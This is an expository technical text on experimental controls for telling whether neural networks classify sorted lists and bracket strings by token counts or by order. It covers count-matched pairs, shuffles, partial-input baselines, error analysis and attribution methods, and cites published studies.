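Scoring whole pairs is more informative than scoring single lists. If a pair counts as correct only when the network classifies both lists correctly, a count-only rule scores 0%, because it gives both lists the same answer. A classifier that guesses each list separately scores about 25%, and a rule that compares the first and last items scores 50%. The count-only rule and the guesser both have an ordinary accuracy of 50%, so only the pair score distinguishes them.

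Two mistakes in building the pairs can spoil the result. The first is to leave lists such as 0000 in the sorted class. They have no unsorted arrangement, so their counts predict the label again. The second is to put one member of a pair in the training set and the other in the test set. A network that has memorised which counts go with which label then gets the test member wrong, and its score can fall well below 50%.

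A high score on these pairs shows that the network does not rely on counts alone, but not that it checks the whole list. A network that checks only five consecutive numbers still gets 99.6% of the lists right.

### One swap of neighbours

Partial checks do well on random shuffles because a shuffle breaks the order in many places. Swapping one randomly chosen pair of neighbours in a sorted list keeps the token counts and breaks the order in only one place. A list of n numbers has n − 1 neighbouring pairs, so a network that checks k of them catches the swap with probability k/(n − 1). It gets every sorted list right, which makes its accuracy

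1/2 + k/(2(n − 1)).

For lists of 20 numbers, the scores are as follows.

| Rule | Unsorted lists are random shuffles | Unsorted lists have one swap |
|---|---|---|
| Any count-only rule | 50% | 50% |
| First number against last | 75% | 50% |
| One fixed neighbouring pair | 75% | 52.6% |
| Five consecutive numbers | 99.6% | 60.5% |
| Ten separate neighbouring pairs | 99.95% | 76.3% |
| All 19 neighbouring pairs | 100% | 100% |

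Unlike random shuffles, one-swap negatives clearly distinguish a network that checks ten pairs from one that applies the full rule. But a score of 76.3% doesn't prove that a network checks exactly ten pairs, because one that checks all 19 and misses nearly half of the swaps would score the same.

Repeated tokens can cause labelling errors. A sorted list of 20 digits contains at most ten different values, so at least 10 of its 19 neighbouring pairs are equal. Swapping an equal pair leaves the list sorted, so a generator that swaps a random neighbouring pair and labels every result "unsorted" would mislabel more than half of its negatives. It should swap only unequal neighbours or recompute the label after the swap.

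A data generator can also mix easy and hard negatives. Random bracket strings are usually unbalanced and easy to recognise as such, so Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, used both kinds of negatives for the balanced-brackets task, with a recipe they call "generate-then-mutate".

1. With probability 2/3, the program builds a balanced string from 1 to 30 pairs of brackets. It either wraps a smaller balanced string in a new pair or joins two smaller balanced strings, and it builds the smaller strings in the same way. With probability 1/3, it generates up to 60 random brackets instead.
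2. With probability 1/2, it swaps the brackets at some randomly chosen pairs of positions.
3. With probability 1/2, independently of step 2, it flips some randomly chosen brackets, turning opening brackets into closing ones and the reverse.

The number of swaps or flips follows a geometric distribution, so small numbers are the most common. Here are some possible results for the string `(())`.

| Change | Result | Equal totals | Balanced |
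|---|---|---|---|
| Swap positions 1 and 4 | `)()(` | yes | no |
| Swap positions 2 and 3 | `()()` | yes | yes |
| Flip position 4 | `(()(` | no | no |

Swaps never change the token counts, so they can produce negatives that a rule comparing only the totals misses. A single flip always makes the totals unequal, so the same rule catches it. Only about one string in six is a balanced string that went through swaps without flips, and some of those swaps have no effect. The rule would therefore get most of the data right.

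This makes an overall score hard to interpret. Zhong and Andreas studied transformers in which only the input and output layers learn and the middle layers keep their random starting weights. Their smallest such networks scored 87.3% on brackets. Separate scores for swapped and flipped strings would show whether the errors came from order or counting.

### Baselines without order

A count-only baseline is a second classifier trained on the same data with the order removed. Its score estimates the count-only ceiling when that ceiling can't be calculated from the generator. The simplest version is a logistic regression, which adds up a learned weight for each token and converts the sum to a probability. Another version removes the original network's access to order by dropping positional encodings, using full attention and averaging over positions. A third keeps the architecture the same but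 sorts every input before training and testing, regardless of label, so that the inputs differ only in their counts.

These are partial-input baselines, which researchers use widely in language tasks. They reduce every training and test example to one chosen part of the input, then train a new model from scratch and test it. *Beyond Leaderboards*, a 2020 survey of such methods, includes deleting, masking and shuffling words in the same category.

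In 2026, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues published nine tasks for testing methods that analyse chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers. One task is to predict whether a model is about to stop reasoning. Another is to tell whether the model chose an answer because the prompt attributed it to a Stanford professor. Their baselines include a logistic regression on TF-IDF scores, which reflect how often each word occurs in a text, with more weight on words that are rare in other texts.

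On seven of the tasks they multiplied the share of positive examples a method got right by the share of negative ones, so guessing scores 0.25. TF-IDF was significantly above this on average, even on out-of-distribution tests, and its average was higher than that of GPT-5.2 reading the text. Word frequencies thus carry real information about the labels, and a more elaborate method has to beat TF-IDF before its score can count as evidence that it uses more than vocabulary. (TF-IDF can also count short phrases, in which case it includes some order.)

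Some of the signal depended on the dataset. On the Stanford professor task, TF-IDF fell from 0.65 to 0.40 when the questions changed to physical common sense. GPT-5.2, which read the text without examples, also fell, from 0.77 to 0.46. Ivanova and colleagues also controlled for length by balancing the two classes within each band of 500 tokens, because longer reasoning is more likely to be near its end.

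A baseline can also use position alone. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examines benchmarks in which a model has to find the step where an AI agent's attempt at a task went wrong. In one benchmark, replaying the run could confirm a decisive step for only 11.1% of the failures. The labels for the rest follow a convention and often mark where the agent gave up, so always naming the last step does well. On one set of 34 failures, a position-only rule could reach 88%. On failures with a confirmed step alone, position was hardly better than guessing.

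A baseline's score depends on the data, not on which rule the main network has learned. If the best count-only classifier scores 50% and the network scores 95%, the network must be using order, but if both score 95%, the network may be using order or counts. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) makes this point about partial-input baselines and tests reliance on a cue by moving it within the record of an agent's run. The error stays where it was, so any change in the answer comes from the cue. According to *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), Srikanth and Rudinger had already proposed using edited inputs to study whether language models rely on one sentence of a pair.

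A control edit for sortedness changes the token counts but keeps the list sorted. For example, replacing 2 5 7 9 with 2 5 5 9 adds a repeat. A network that labels lists by their repeats will change its answer, while a network that compares the first and last tokens or checks the full order will not. A network whose answer stays the same may still depend on a different count, so the experimenter has to choose each edit to test for a particular one.

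### When a baseline finds nothing

If a count-only baseline scores 50%, the counts may be uninformative or the baseline may be too weak. In the 20-bit data from the previous section, a string with very few or very many 1s is probably sorted, so a logistic regression on the number of 1s finds no useful weight and outputs about 0.5 for every string. The best single threshold on the number of 1s scores 64%, while the best possible count-only classifier scores 78%. A small neural network given the counts can learn to label both extremes "sorted".

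A baseline that sees only part of the input can also miss a pattern that extends beyond that part. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) demonstrated this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, using sentence pairs from SNLI. They added one code word to the first sentence and another to the second. Word A with B meant entailment, A with D meant neutral and A with F meant contradiction, and two other sets of combinations worked the same way. Each code word appeared equally often with all three labels, so a model that sees the code words from only one sentence can do no better than chance, while a model that sees both can determine the label without understanding either sentence.

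The unaltered SNLI data contains a natural example of a shortcut that spans both sentences. A BERT classifier that saw only the second sentence scored 70.10%, against 88.28% with both sentences. Adding the last noun of the first sentence raised the score to 74.6%, and the classifier solved 15% of the examples it had got wrong from the second sentence alone. One of these nouns was "camera". Many SNLI examples describe happy children smiling at cameras, so "camera" together with a crying boy pointed to a contradiction. This combination is no better a reason for the label than a single suspicious word, but a baseline that sees only the second sentence cannot detect it.

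Feng and colleagues also warn against relying on baselines to filter a dataset. SWAG, a multiple-choice test of common sense, used wrong answers selected so that an ensemble of weak classifiers could not reject them. BERT, a much stronger model that received the full input, then solved the test easily. In the sortedness task, an experimenter could similarly discard every unsorted list whose first number is larger than its last. Comparing the first and last numbers would then give only 50% accuracy, but most other partial checks would still work.

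### Artifacts in the control set

Building hard negatives can introduce new differences between the classes. The best-documented case is in tests of vision-language models, which match pictures with text. Such a test typically shows a model an image, a correct caption and a hard negative that a program made by replacing a word, swapping two words or shuffling all the words. Choosing the correct caption is supposed to require both the image and the word order.

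*SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested two models that never saw the images. One rated how plausible each caption was, the other rated its grammar, and each chose the caption it rated higher. On nine of ten existing tasks, these blind models did better than the best of 17 versions of CLIP, a widely used vision-language model. In one negative caption, made by swapping two nouns, the grass is eating the horse. The swap kept the word counts fixed but made the caption implausible, so a model could reject it without seeing the image.

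For their repair, the researchers first told ChatGPT to write new negatives that were sensible and grammatical. People then removed any that described the image correctly. Next, the researchers subtracted the negative's score from the correct caption's, for both plausibility and grammar. They used the two differences to place each example on a grid and kept equal numbers from opposite cells. If the correct caption scored about 0.3 higher on plausibility and 0.2 higher on grammar in 80 examples, and the negative scored higher by the same amounts in 20, they would keep 20 of each. After this balancing, neither score predicts which caption is correct. They left out shuffled captions because these are very unlikely to read naturally.

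Training models on hard negatives gave much smaller improvements on the repaired test than on earlier tests. The models had at least partly learned to recognise artificial captions. A sortedness network trained and tested on the same kind of negatives could benefit from an artifact in the same way.

Balancing removes only the differences someone has measured. *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar* (2025) identifies four biases in tests of this kind and reports that simple cues such as caption length can match CLIP's performance. *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025) prefers a successor, SugarCrepe++, in which differences in wording are no longer enough to identify the right caption.

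The older Winoground test avoids the problem by design. Each item has two captions with the same words in different orders, and an image for each caption. A blind model prefers the same caption for both images, so it is right about exactly one of them, just as a count-only rule is right about one member of a count-matched pair. But *BiVLC* (2024) cites an analysis by Diwan and colleagues in which only 171 of Winoground's 400 items tested how words combine. Many items are hard for other reasons, such as small, out-of-focus objects, so a low score on Winoground is weak evidence that a model ignores word order.

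### Shuffling at test time and in training

Shuffling only the test inputs measures how much a trained network depends on order. For example, a network trained on the original data might be tested on shuffled versions of sorted lists of 20 different numbers. If it uses only token counts, none of its answers will change. If it compares the first and last numbers, about half will change, and if it checks the full order, virtually all will.

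Retraining means shuffling the training inputs as well, keeping their original labels, and training a new network on them. The new network can use only the counts, so its accuracy approaches the count-only ceiling. The table shows both methods for the 20-bit data. All scores use the labels from before the shuffle.

| Rule the original network learned | Original test strings | Test strings shuffled | New network trained and tested on shuffled strings |
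|---|---|---|---|
| Best count-only rule | 78% | 78% | 78% |
| First bit is 0 and last bit is 1 | 83% | 46% | 78% |
| Full order rule | 100% | 55% | 78% |

The last column is the same in every row because retraining replaces the network under study. It shows how much the counts could contribute, while the middle column shows what the original network used. The full order rule gets 55% because a shuffled sorted string is almost always unsorted, which makes the old label wrong and counts the network's correct answer as an error.

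Another problem with test-time shuffling is that it can make inputs unfamiliar as well as disordered. Language models train on little scrambled text, so their predictions may get worse even if the lost order contained nothing useful. Sortedness networks usually train on many unsorted lists, which reduces the problem. It returns if all the unsorted lists in training have just one swap, or if repeats occur only in the unsorted class. In the second case, shuffling a sorted list produces a disordered list without repeats, a combination absent from training.

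O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, separated lost information from unfamiliarity by training a new language model for each way of altering the earlier text. They measured the share of usable information that an alteration removes as

(loss with altered text − loss with full text) / (loss without the text − loss with full text).

A value of 0 means that the alteration removed nothing useful, and 1 means that the altered text was no more useful than no text. A model that had not trained on the alterations sometimes gave different results when tested on them. Keeping only the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in distant text slightly improved the predictions of a model trained on such text but clearly worsened those of the model that wasn't.

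The formula also works for the 20-bit data. The full order rule has a log loss of 0 bits, a network with no input has 1 bit, and the best count-only network has 0.67 bits. Shuffling therefore removes 67% of the usable information about the label. Test-time shuffling or count-matched pairs are still necessary to determine whether a particular network was using that information.

### Shuffles that keep neighbouring pairs

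An ordinary shuffle destroys both the overall arrangement of a sequence and its local patterns. If a network's answers change after one, the network might depend on the overall arrangement or only on which tokens are next to each other. A pair-preserving shuffle keeps the number of times each token directly follows another, along with the token counts and the first and last tokens.

Biologists developed this method for DNA and RNA, where neighbouring letters affect the stability of a molecule. In 1985, Altschul and Erickson published the first version that makes every permitted arrangement equally likely, according to *uShuffle* (Jiang, Anderson and colleagues, 2008). The method works as follows for the balanced string `(())()`.

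1. List what follows each token. An opening bracket is followed once by `(` and twice by `)`. A closing bracket is followed once by `)` and once by `(`.
2. For every token except the one that ends the string, choose which of these steps to use last. Following the last steps from any token must eventually lead to the final token. The string ends in `)`, so the last step from `(` must go to `)`.
3. Put the remaining steps from each token in random order.
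4. Start from the original first token and follow the lists, using each step once.

Without the rule in step 2, the walk could get stuck. If the last step from `(` went to another `(`, the walk could reach the end of the list for `)` with that step still unused. Each token's list has two possible orders, which together give four strings.

| Steps from `(` in order | Steps from `)` in order | Result | Balanced |
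|---|---|---|---|
| `(` `)` `)` | `)` `(` | `(())()` | yes |
| `(` `)` `)` | `(` `)` | `(()())` | yes |
| `)` `(` `)` | `)` `(` | `())(()` | **no** |
| `)` `(` `)` | `(` `)` | `()(())` | yes |

A rule based on token counts, neighbouring pairs or the two end brackets gives all four strings the same answer. The full rule rejects only the third, so the third string and the original are a harder test than an ordinary count-matched pair.

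With more than two kinds of token, there may be several ways to choose the last steps, and the program has to pick among them with equal probability. Jiang and colleagues do this with a fast method based on random walks. A simpler alternative is to generate each token at random according to how often it followed the previous one in the original sequence. *Detection of non-coding RNAs on the basis of predicted secondary structure formation* notes that sequences made this way match the original pair frequencies only approximately.

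The choice of shuffle can change a conclusion, as *Considerations in the identification of functional RNA structural elements in genomic alignments* shows in a test of programs that search genomes for RNA structures. On human and mouse sequences, the programs' scores differed clearly from their scores on ordinary shuffles, which looked like evidence of structure. But scores on pair-preserving shuffles were nearly the same as the original scores, so the estimated rate of false positives rose drastically. The result held when the researchers kept only shuffles that differed from the original in at least half their positions, a check against the possibility that such constrained shuffling had left the sequences almost unchanged.

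The pair-preserving shuffle never changes whether a list is sorted, because it keeps the neighbouring pairs that determine the answer. If no number repeats, each number has only one possible successor, so the shuffle returns the original list. In an unsorted list with repeats, the shuffle may move the out-of-order pair, so it can still reveal a network that checks fixed positions. The full order rule still gives "unsorted", but the output of a network that checks only positions 1 to 5 may change.

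### New values and new lengths

Testing on new combinations of tokens can expose memorised examples and count rules tied to particular values. Zhong and Andreas ran such a test on a network trained to add two numbers from 0 to 198 and give the remainder after division by 199. They held out 5% of all pairs. When they trained only the output layer, the network got 47.9% of the training pairs right but 0.4% of the held-out pairs, close to the 0.5% expected from guessing. It had memorised many of the training pairs without learning a rule that worked on new ones.

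The held-out combinations should consist of tokens that occur in training. A transformer learns a separate vector for each token, and the vector of a token that never appeared in training contains no useful information about the size of the number it represents. Even a network that compares neighbours correctly would fail on lists with such a token. An experimenter can leave every list that contains both 3 and 7 out of training, then test on those lists. The network will have been trained on lists with each number but never had to compare the two.

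Restricting the values also detects a network that relies on the range leak described earlier, where a number above 70 almost always meant "unsorted". On a balanced test set with only numbers above 70, such a network labels every sequence "unsorted" and scores 50%. A network that only compares the first number with the last still scores 75% when the unsorted sequences are random shuffles, so restricting the values does little to distinguish partial checks from the full rule.

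Testing on longer lists can reveal that a classifier checks only part of the list, if the negatives are hard enough. Suppose a network trained on lists of ten numbers has learned to check only the nine neighbouring pairs in the first ten positions. On one-swap negatives it scores 100% at length 10, 73.7% at length 20 and 59.2% at length 50. On random shuffles it would score almost 100% at all three lengths, because a shuffle nearly always disturbs the first ten positions. The longer lists must also be count-matched, because count leaks can grow with length.

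A network that learned the right comparison can still fail on longer lists, because positions beyond the training length may have positional encodings that training never adjusted. Holding out a length in the middle of the training range reduces this problem. If a network trains on lists of 5 to 9 and 11 to 20 numbers, a test at length 10 uses only positions that occurred in training.

### The controls by candidate rule

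The partial check in this table compares the first token with the last or, for bracket strings, checks the two end brackets. The list scores are for lists of 20 different numbers, with the same number of examples in each class.

| Control | What stays fixed | Count-only rule | Partial check | Full order rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count-matched pairs with random shuffles | Token counts | 50% | 75% | 100% |
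| Count-matched pairs, both lists must be right | Token counts | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| One swap of neighbours | Token counts and most of the order | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Count-only baseline, or retraining on shuffled data | Token counts and original labels | Count-only ceiling | Same ceiling | Same ceiling |
| Shuffling sorted lists at test time | Token counts | No answers change | About half change | Virtually all change |
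| Changing the counts of a sorted list | Sorted order | Answers can change | No answers change | No answers change |
| Pair-preserving shuffle of balanced brackets | Token counts, neighbouring pairs and both ends | No answers change | No answers change | Answers change when the result is unbalanced |
| Longer lists with one swap | Token counts within each pair | 50% | 50% | 100%, if the rule carries over to new positions |

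## Reading the misclassified examples

A network's mistakes can suggest rules that no one has thought to test with a control. If a network calls the sorted lists 2 2 5 7 and 1 4 4 8 "unsorted" but gets 2 5 7 9 right, it may be reacting to repeated digits. Checking such a guess takes five steps.

1. Run the network on a balanced test set and save its answer to every list, including those it gets right. Separate the sorted lists it called "unsorted" from the unsorted lists it called "sorted".
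2. Within each class, group the lists by features such as length or repeats, and compare the error rates of the groups.
3. Write each suspected rule as a short program that can label any list.
4. Compare the program's answers with the network's answers, not with the true labels. A program that matches the labels solves the task, but only a program that reproduces the network's mistakes as well describes the network.
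5. Generate new lists on which the remaining candidate rules disagree, and see which rule predicts the network's answers.

### Choosing the groups

The table gives seven useful features, with their values for the unsorted list 9 5 7 2. An out-of-order pair is any two numbers in the list, adjacent or not, where the larger comes first.

| Feature | Value for 9 5 7 2 | Pattern to look for | Possible explanation |
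|---|---|---|---|
| Class | Unsorted | All errors are on unsorted lists | Partial check |
| Token counts | One each of 2, 5, 7 and 9 | Rearranging a list rarely changes the answer | Count-only rule |
| Out-of-order pairs | 5 of 6 | Errors are rarer when there are more of these pairs | Partial check |
| Place of the first violation | Positions 1 and 2 | Errors begin beyond a certain position | Only the start of the list matters |
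| Size of the first violation | 9 − 5 = 4 | Errors are concentrated at small differences | Imprecise comparison of values |
| Repeats | None | Errors on sorted lists with repeats | Repeat rule, or < in place of ≤ |
| Length | 4 | Errors become more common in longer lists | Fixed number of comparisons |

Suppose a network checks only the first five numbers in lists of ten, and each unsorted list has one swapped pair of neighbours. If we group the unsorted lists by the position of the swap, the error rate is 0% for the first four neighbouring pairs and 100% for the last five. Grouping them by the difference between the swapped numbers gives an error rate of about 56% in every group, which doesn't show that the network ignores the last five numbers.

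The correctly classified lists matter as much as the errors. On 1,000 balanced lists with random shuffles, the same network makes only about four mistakes. The misclassified shuffles are the only ones that begin with five numbers in order. Mild disorder doesn't explain the mistakes as well. The misclassified shuffles average 17.5 out-of-order pairs, compared with 22.5 for all shuffles, but the network correctly classifies nearly all of the roughly 90 shuffles in the test set with 17 or fewer.

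Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) describe in *Errudite* how often researchers neglect this comparison. The ten papers they surveyed on language tasks sampled only 50 to 200 mistakes for error analysis, frequently less than 5% of the total. The error categories were also vague. When experts tried to reproduce one published error type from the same description, their versions covered between 13.8% and 45.2% of all errors. Wu and colleagues therefore built a tool in which users define each group with an exact query that applies to the whole dataset.

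They demonstrated the tool on a network that answers questions about a passage. Four of the ten experts in their study suspected that the network often confused two names of the same type, such as the names of two people. The tool found 192 such mistakes, which seemed to support the idea. But when the answer was a name, date or similar item, the network was exactly right 80% of the time, and this fell only to 79% when the passage contained another item of the same type.

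Wu and colleagues replaced each wrongly chosen name with a meaningless symbol to test whether the competing names had caused the 192 mistakes. The network then gave the correct answer in 91 cases, switched to a different wrong answer in 56 and still chose the altered text in 45. Competing names therefore caused many of these mistakes, although their presence hardly changed the network's overall accuracy. *TACRED Revisited* (2020) applies the same steps to networks that identify how two people or organisations in a sentence are related.

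The equivalent test for sortedness is to change 2 2 5 7 to 1 2 5 7. If the repeated 2 caused the network's "unsorted" output, the output should change to "sorted".

### A constructed example with 500 pairs

Suppose a network classifies 500 count-matched pairs of four-digit lists, in which the unsorted lists are random shuffles. The table compares the network's results, which are invented, with those of a fair coin, a coin that gives "sorted" 62% of the time, and a program that always answers "sorted". The coin rows show expected numbers.

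| Classifier | Both right | Both wrong | Both called sorted | Both called unsorted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 125 | 125 | 125 | 125 | 50% |
| Biased coin | 118 | 118 | 192 | 72 | 50% |
| Always "sorted" | 0 | 0 | 500 | 0 | 50% |
| Network | 12 | 8 | 300 | 180 | 50.4% |

The network gives both members of a pair the same label in 480 of 500 pairs, or 96%. A fair coin would do so in about 250 pairs, and rarely in more than 272. A coin biased to give "sorted" as often as the network does matches in only 264. A coin biased enough to match in 96% of pairs would label nearly all of those pairs sorted, but the network labels 180 pairs unsorted.

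The network's answer therefore depends mainly on something the members of a pair share. To find out what that is, we can group the pairs by a feature of their token counts, such as whether any digit repeats.

| Pairs | Both called sorted | Both called unsorted | Different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 310 without a repeated digit | 290 | 8 | 12 |
| 190 with a repeated digit | 10 | 172 | 8 |

The network classifies both lists as sorted in 94% of the pairs without repeats and 5% of the pairs with repeats, so it is using the counts. If it always gave the same answer, the proportions in the two rows would be identical, and if it had a bias unrelated to the counts, they would be similar.

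The other 20 pairs show that the rule doesn't depend on token counts alone. But the network is right about only 12 of them, and coin flips would do at least that well 25% of the time. If it had been right about all 20, that would have been strong evidence that it could detect order, though only weakly, because coin flips would do this about once in a million tries. Its overall accuracy would still have been only 52%.

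Matching answers on two lists with the same token counts are stronger evidence of a count-only rule when one list is a random shuffle of the other. If the lists differ only by a swap of neighbouring digits, they also match in every other position. A network that answers "sorted" whenever the first digit is below 5 would then give the same answer to both lists in most pairs, even though its rule depends on position. Testing several random shuffles of each list distinguishes this rule from a count-only one.

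### Agreement with candidate rules

The repeat rule, which answers "sorted" when no digit repeats, gives the same answer as the network on 944 of the 1,000 lists. Some agreement is inevitable, because two classifiers that both usually answer "sorted" will often coincide. Cohen's κ (kappa) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The expected agreement is what two independent classifiers would reach if they assigned each label as often as these two do. The network and the repeat rule each label 62% of the lists "sorted", so the expected agreement is 0.62² + 0.38² = 0.529, and κ is (0.944 − 0.529)/(1 − 0.529) = 0.88.

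| Candidate rule | Accuracy of the rule | Agreement with the network | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No digit repeats | 50% | 94.4% | 0.88 |
| Always "sorted" | 50% | 62.0% | 0 |
| First ≤ last | about 75% | about 56% | about 0 |
| Full order rule | 100% | 50.4% | 0.01 |

The rule that best describes the network is no better than chance at the task. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) interpret κ for classifiers that give each answer equally often, as the network and the repeat rule do. We would get a κ of 0.88 if the network copied the rule's answer on 88% of the lists and answered the rest independently of the rule, giving each answer equally often.

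This version of κ can mislead when the networks are accurate. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) points out that two classifiers with 95% accuracy agree on 90.5% of examples even if their mistakes are unrelated, which gives a κ of 0.81 on balanced lists. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) proposed a measure called error consistency for comparing image classifiers with people. It avoids this problem by recording only whether each answer is right and calculating the expected agreement from the two accuracies, so κ is 0 when the mistakes are unrelated.

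Error consistency is difficult to use when mistakes are rare. Klein and colleagues note that it is undefined if both classifiers are perfect and always 0 if exactly one is. They estimate its uncertainty with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new sample of the same size from the results, with replacement, and recalculates κ. In their simulations, a 95% interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 examples. They also found that many published differences between vision models were not statistically significant. For count-matched pairs, the bootstrap should draw whole pairs, because the answers within a pair are related.

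### Errors of a small sorting network

In January 2023, Qi and Zhong trained tiny transformers, with one layer, one head and about 15,000 weights, to output a list of digits in sorted order. When the training lists were random, a network with causal masking did poorly on lists with many copies of the same digit, especially if the values were close together, as in 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 1. It often made mistakes near the middle of the output, where the digits change from 0 to 1. Only about one in 217,000 random lists of ten digits has exactly two different values, so training included very few examples of this kind.

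Qi and Zhong then changed the training data. Their new generator first chose which digits a list could contain, for example a random subset or all the digits between two random ones, and then drew the list from those. The resulting network sorted 98.6% of random lists and 96.8% of lists from the new generator. Qi and Zhong give no scores from before the change, so the size of the improvement is unclear. The network still made errors on some lists with only two distinct digits. Given six 8s and four 9s, it wrote seven 8s and three 9s. Given five 1s and five 9s, it wrote an 8 where the first 9 should have been.

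Qi and Zhong suspected that the network was mixing two methods. One is to find the smallest number larger than the digit just written, which fails when that digit should appear again. The other is to work out the digit at each position directly from the whole list. To test this, they stopped the attention weights from depending on the digit just written. The loss fell from 0.015 to about 0.0003 and accuracy rose to 100%. This is good evidence that access to the previous digit was causing the errors, though Qi and Zhong were not certain they had identified the full mixture of methods.

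Another of their networks used full attention and made no mistakes in initial testing. In a million more lists, they found two failures, both on lists with only two different digits. For a list of one 0 and seven 9s, the network wrote a 5 in second place. A new test of 4,000 lists from the same generator would have less than a 1% chance of including such a failure. The spacing between values can also matter. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* reports networks with perfect measured accuracy that fail on runs of consecutive integers.

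### Highlighting the input

Software can also help find candidate rules by highlighting the tokens that seem to matter most for a particular answer. Different methods often score the same token differently. In one film review, Bastings and colleagues found that one method scored the word "eastwood" highest and two others scored it lowest.

They used the planted shortcuts described earlier to check which highlights were correct. A good method should rank the planted tokens at the top. Precision is the share of planted tokens found in the top one token for the single-token shortcut, and in the top two for the ordered pair. The table gives the range of precision over three datasets for three methods.

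- Gradient size measures how strongly the output reacts to small changes in a token's vector.
- Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the vector itself.
- LIME hides random groups of tokens and fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs.

| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, one token | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | 99% | 96–100% | 37–100% | 51–56% |
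| Gradient times input | 29–59% | 31–50% | 100% | 81–92% |
| LIME, 3,000 alterations | 98–100% | 71–78% | 100% | 66–85% |

Gradient size worked very well for BERT and gradient times input worked well for the LSTM, but neither was reliable for both. Precision near 50% on ordered pairs can mean that a method finds one planted token and misses the other. Integrated gradients, a fourth method, averages gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one, and its results depended on the choice of neutral input. On short film reviews, its precision for BERT's ordered pairs was 14% with padding tokens as the neutral input and 71% with mask tokens. All these results come from single training runs.

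Even a perfect highlight would not reveal the rule the network uses. If a method highlights the 7 and the 5 in 2 7 5 9, the network might be comparing them, or it might associate 7s and 5s with unsorted lists whatever their order. Swapping the two tokens would distinguish these possibilities. Bastings and colleagues acknowledge that highlights do not show how tokens interact.

Later work has looked for better methods. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, tested methods that score combinations of tokens. They trained networks to classify strings from a formal language perfectly, so that they knew which grammatical rules the methods should recover. Some methods succeeded, but only in particular configurations.

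*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) planted actors' names as shortcuts in film reviews and traced their effect through a language model. Some attention heads in later layers attended to the names and changed the prediction. A highlighting method based on these heads separated shortcut tokens from other tokens better than the existing methods it was compared with. It also showed that the model formed its prediction before processing the whole review.

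Attention weights alone are less informative. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) concludes that attention weights show which tokens a model attends to but not why those tokens matter for the answer. It recommends using planted shortcuts to test attribution methods on text classifiers, since many real confounders are also single words or fixed phrases. Before trusting a method's highlights on a sortedness network, an experimenter could train a copy of the network on lists with a planted shortcut and check that the method highlights it.

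### Rare errors and overlapping rules

When a network makes no errors, its least confident correct answers can be examined instead. Qi and Zhong also trained a network to sort ten different numbers from 0 to 14, which passed a test covering all 3,003 possible sets of numbers. Its highest loss was on a rearrangement of 0, 6, 7, 8 and so on to 14, where the gap after the 0 is the largest possible. The network's attention had a matching weakness, with more weight on the number it had just written than on a number six higher. Qi and Zhong think it sorted these lists correctly because it had seen all of them in training.

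Searching through many groups also produces patterns by luck. If an experimenter compares 40 unrelated groups at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 87%. *Towards Automated Error Analysis* (2022) uses machine learning to find rules that describe a system's errors. This makes the search faster, but the experimenter still needs new lists to test a rule. Those lists should come from a generator designed after the experimenter has written down the rule and its predictions.

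Some rules give the same answers on all the original data. In the constructed example, "no digit repeats" and "at least four different digits" agree on every four-digit list. They disagree on the five-digit list 2 2 5 7 9, which contains a repeat and four different digits. If the network also trained on five-digit lists, testing it on a few dozen new lists like this one would usually show which rule describes it better. But if it trained only on four-digit lists, its answers to longer ones may instead reflect positions that were absent from its training data.

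## Word order in language models

A short program can label any list as sorted or unsorted, but the labels for natural text come from people's judgements. Word counts often predict these labels for good reasons. For example, a film review that contains "thrilling" is usually positive, wherever the word appears. A language model that gives the same answer after the words are shuffled may therefore be using the right evidence.

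Between 2020 and 2022, several research groups shuffled the words in language tasks and found that accuracy often fell only a little. At least three explanations are possible.

- The model ignores order, even when order changes the correct answer.
- The task doesn't need order, because the words alone are enough to predict most labels.
- The shuffle left order information behind, for example by keeping some words next to their old neighbours.

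As with sortedness, shuffling the test sentences gives evidence about a particular model, and retraining without order gives evidence about the task, but only if the shuffle removed the order.

### Shuffling the test sentences

Models such as BERT first learn to fill in missing words in a large body of text (pretraining) and then train on labelled examples of one task (fine-tuning). In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. They kept only the test examples that a model had classified correctly, balanced the two classes and shuffled the words of one sentence in each example. Accuracy was therefore 100% before shuffling, and chance level was 50%.

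| Task | Question | All words shuffled | Two nouns swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI | Does the text answer the question? | 89% | 94% |
| SST-2 | Is the film review positive? | 84% | 98% |
| MRPC | Do the two sentences mean the same? | 84% | 97% |
| QQP | Are the two Quora questions duplicates? | 83% | 87% |
| RTE | Does one text imply the other? | 76% | 86% |
| CoLA | Is the sentence grammatical? | 51% | 72% |

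The models' score of 51% on CoLA is at chance level, but it is evidence that they use word order. They labelled most of the shuffled sentences ungrammatical, which is correct, but the scoring used the labels from before the shuffle. Their average confidence rose slightly, from 0.93 to 0.95, which also suggests that they were not guessing.

On the other five tasks, the models mostly kept their answers and their confidence after the words were shuffled. Some of this is reasonable, since a shuffled review still contains its positive words. On QQP, one noun swap turned a question about how smoking marijuana causes lung cancer into "How can smoking cancer give you lung marijuana?" The models often called a question and its shuffled version duplicates, which is harder to defend.

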